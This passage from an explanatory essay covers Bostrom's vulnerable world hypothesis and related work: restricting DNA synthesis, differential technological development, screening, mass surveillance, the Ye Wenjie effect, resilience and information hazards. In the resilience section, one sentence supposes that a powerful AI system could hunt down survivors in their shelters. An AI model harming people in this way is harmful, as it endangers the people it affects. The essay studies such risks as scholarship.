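Restricting access works without identifying who is dangerous. It also prevents accidents, since people cannot release an organism they don't have. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. This would hinder lone attackers and hobbyists far more than governments, which could build their own machines. It would not stop an insider at one of the companies, and restricting access would not help if the weapon needed only common household objects.

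Delaying a dangerous technology can help even if every technology eventually spreads. When scientists say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't, Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of money if it had no effect on when the discovery happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new weapon arrives two years before the defence against it and creates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until the defence is ready. The total risk is about 21 per cent. Delaying the weapon by six months, while work on the defence continues, reduces this to about 17 per cent. Bostrom calls the general policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development".

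*Surviving a technological future* (Callaghan, 2018) instead identifies openness in discovery as the key to surviving dangerous technologies. The two views conflict most over ideas, because a secret that hinders attackers may also hinder people working on a defence. They conflict less over materials, since a laboratory can publish its research on a disease while restricting access to samples.

### Screening for the person who would press the button

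Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million would press a button that killed everyone. There would be 800 such people among eight billion. A test that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would be far better than any real test of character. It would flag 792 of the 800, along with about 8 million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 would press the button, and the eight people the test missed might still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

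Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this test flagged would imprison about 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter, a hundred times as many.

A second test of the same quality would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 8,000, and about one in 11 of the people still flagged would be a true case. But this assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A harmless but angry loner who seemed dangerous on the first test would probably seem dangerous on the second too.

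Screening laboratory staff is more practical because there are far fewer of them. If 20,000 people had access to dangerous materials, the test would flag only about 20, few enough to interview. Almost all of them would be innocent if the rate of would-be attackers were the same one in 10 million. But would-be attackers may seek out these jobs. If that raised the rate among staff to one in 10,000, the test would probably flag two true cases and 20 innocent people. Finding those two would matter more than finding two would-be attackers outside laboratories, because they already have the means to attack.

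Some countries screen people who have access to dangerous pathogens. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, American institutions that handled these pathogens had to assess the suitability of staff with access, and federal agencies also vetted those staff. He pointed out that an attacker could look for a job in a country with laxer rules, and that the rules concentrated on samples of organisms although information and techniques were becoming the greater worry. Screening for malice would also miss scientists who are merely careless. Training and supervision are better protection against mistakes.

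### Watching everyone

Screening is meant to predict who will become an attacker, and surveillance to find people already preparing an attack. Bostrom argues that if almost anyone could easily cause mass destruction, governments would need to be able to stop practically every attempt before it succeeded.

To illustrate this, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI software analyses the recordings. If the software flags something suspicious, an official looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. False alarms would be less harmful than in a screening programme that jailed people, because most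 would end with a question. But if the software raised one false alarm per thousand people each day, officials would have to deal with 8 million a day.

Surveillance inside a country does not stop its government from starting a war. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda, so better control at home might even make such wars worse. For dangers from states, he thinks the world would need global governance strong enough to ban a weapon and enforce the ban. Some dangers would require both surveillance and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could become a haven for attackers, and other countries would want some way to force it to do so.

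Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a very dangerous invention adds a reason to build either system, and that the reason is stronger the more likely such an invention is. He does not conclude that the world should build them. He says that his paper almost entirely leaves out their disadvantages, and that this does not mean they are minor. Surveillance could help despots defeat rebellions or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. A world government could fall under the control of a harmful ideology, with no rival states left to show a better way.

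Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger could be a mistake, because a surveillance system would take years to build and somebody might publish a simple method of mass destruction before it was ready. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, but he leaves open how well that would work.

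Humanity could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom's hypothesis covers, but not from a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe therefore needs stronger evidence to support mass surveillance than the hypothesis alone provides. Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" to mean the possibility that existential risk researchers will recommend measures that do humanity more harm than good, and they think there are many historical precedents.

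### Could surveillance create more attackers?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that oppression may increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual"). Ye Wenjie is a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. The effect named after her is the claim that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could start a vicious circle in which control creates enemies of humanity, whose existence then seems to justify more control.

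The main example is fictional, and Ćirković names no real person who followed Ye's path. Even in the novel, her chief collaborator is an American billionaire with radical ecological beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski, Ellison and Bartkus lived in the United States. The known cases do not suggest that living under totalitarian rule is the usual cause, although free countries may keep better records of such people.

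The vicious circle also depends on how effective the surveillance is. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of attackers but doubles the number of people who want to attack. If there were 800 before, there would now be 1,600, of whom 160 would get through. The surveillance would still have reduced the danger, unless a single attacker was enough to cause a catastrophe. The number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. But if the surveillance stops only 30 per cent of them, a 43 per cent increase is enough. The argument is therefore most worrying for partial surveillance that angers people but fails to stop most of them.

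Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise people who already want to destroy civilisation. He suggests that people who turned against humanity because of tyranny may be easier to win back, since their opposition to it probably reflects some moral sense. He acknowledges that this needs further research, and that the world could be unlucky enough to need something like the Panopticon anyway.

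### Preparing for the damage

Governments can build resilience without spying on anyone. Outbreak monitoring, hospitals and better air filters help against a disease whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack, even if the source is unknown. Bostrom suggests giving such work extra support. Food stores could help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, since all three can ruin harvests.

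Resilience is therefore useful when nobody can tell how likely an attack is or who might carry it out. It can also be hard to sabotage. A spoiler attack might disable the only mission able to deflect an asteroid, but it could hardly destroy thousands of separate food stores.

Even so, the actor matters to some extent. Unlike a natural virus, attackers can deliberately look for a disease that existing filters and vaccines don't stop. A powerful AI system could hunt down survivors in their shelters. Resilience is little help against a permanent tyranny, in which people survive but cannot remove their rulers. Ćirković considers settling space the best protection against nearly all such dangers, though he accepts that it won't happen soon. A distant colony would be well protected from a pandemic on Earth, but much less so from a machine that could follow the colonists.

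### Could the research itself be dangerous?

Research on people who want to destroy the world might give someone the idea of doing so. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A weapon's blueprint is an obvious example, but information can be hazardous without technical details. An attacker has countless plans to choose from, and experts who discuss the worst dangers may show which are most promising. Bostrom calls this an "attention hazard", and it can arise even if the idea is already public.

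Publicity can also provide bad role models. Goethe's novel about the suicide of a young man named Werther came out in 1774, and a wave of suicides among young men followed. Bostrom cites several later studies that linked news coverage of prominent suicides to imitation. Some school attackers have also imitated the Columbine killers. A catalogue of people who wished for the end of humanity might give a lonely reader people to admire and make him feel less alone in his views.

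In the subtitle of a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*, Torres asked whether agential risk is "an unavoidable but dangerous topic". Torres had already argued in *Agential Risks* that nobody can get an accurate picture of the danger without studying the agents. In the *Bulletin*, Torres complained that a "hardware bias" had led scholars to concentrate on superintelligent machines, and urged scholars and governments to recognise that human agents could also cause a catastrophe.

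These are good reasons to do the research, but not necessarily to publish it. The police could learn about motives and warning signs from confidential reports, but confidential research is harder to correct. Meggitt could challenge careless uses of the word "apocalyptic" only because other scholars had published them. Trying to suppress information can also backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

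Publishing research on motives probably adds little to the danger. Kaczynski's manifesto has been public since 1995, and a person who already wants everyone dead does not need a journal article to supply a reason. Detailed comparisons of possible attacks are riskier, because they could help such a person choose one. Torres's case for continuing is therefore stronger for research on who might attack than for research on how they might do it. Writing style may matter too, since Bostrom warns that a vivid description can affect readers in ways that a dry account of the same event does not.

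The problem is more serious for Ćirković's proposal that researchers map which future technologies could lead to which others, so that governments can see the dangerous ones coming. He answers the objection that this is too complicated by arguing that researchers don't need to understand every technology in detail. But attackers could also use the map to find a devastating invention, perhaps years before anyone had a defence against it.
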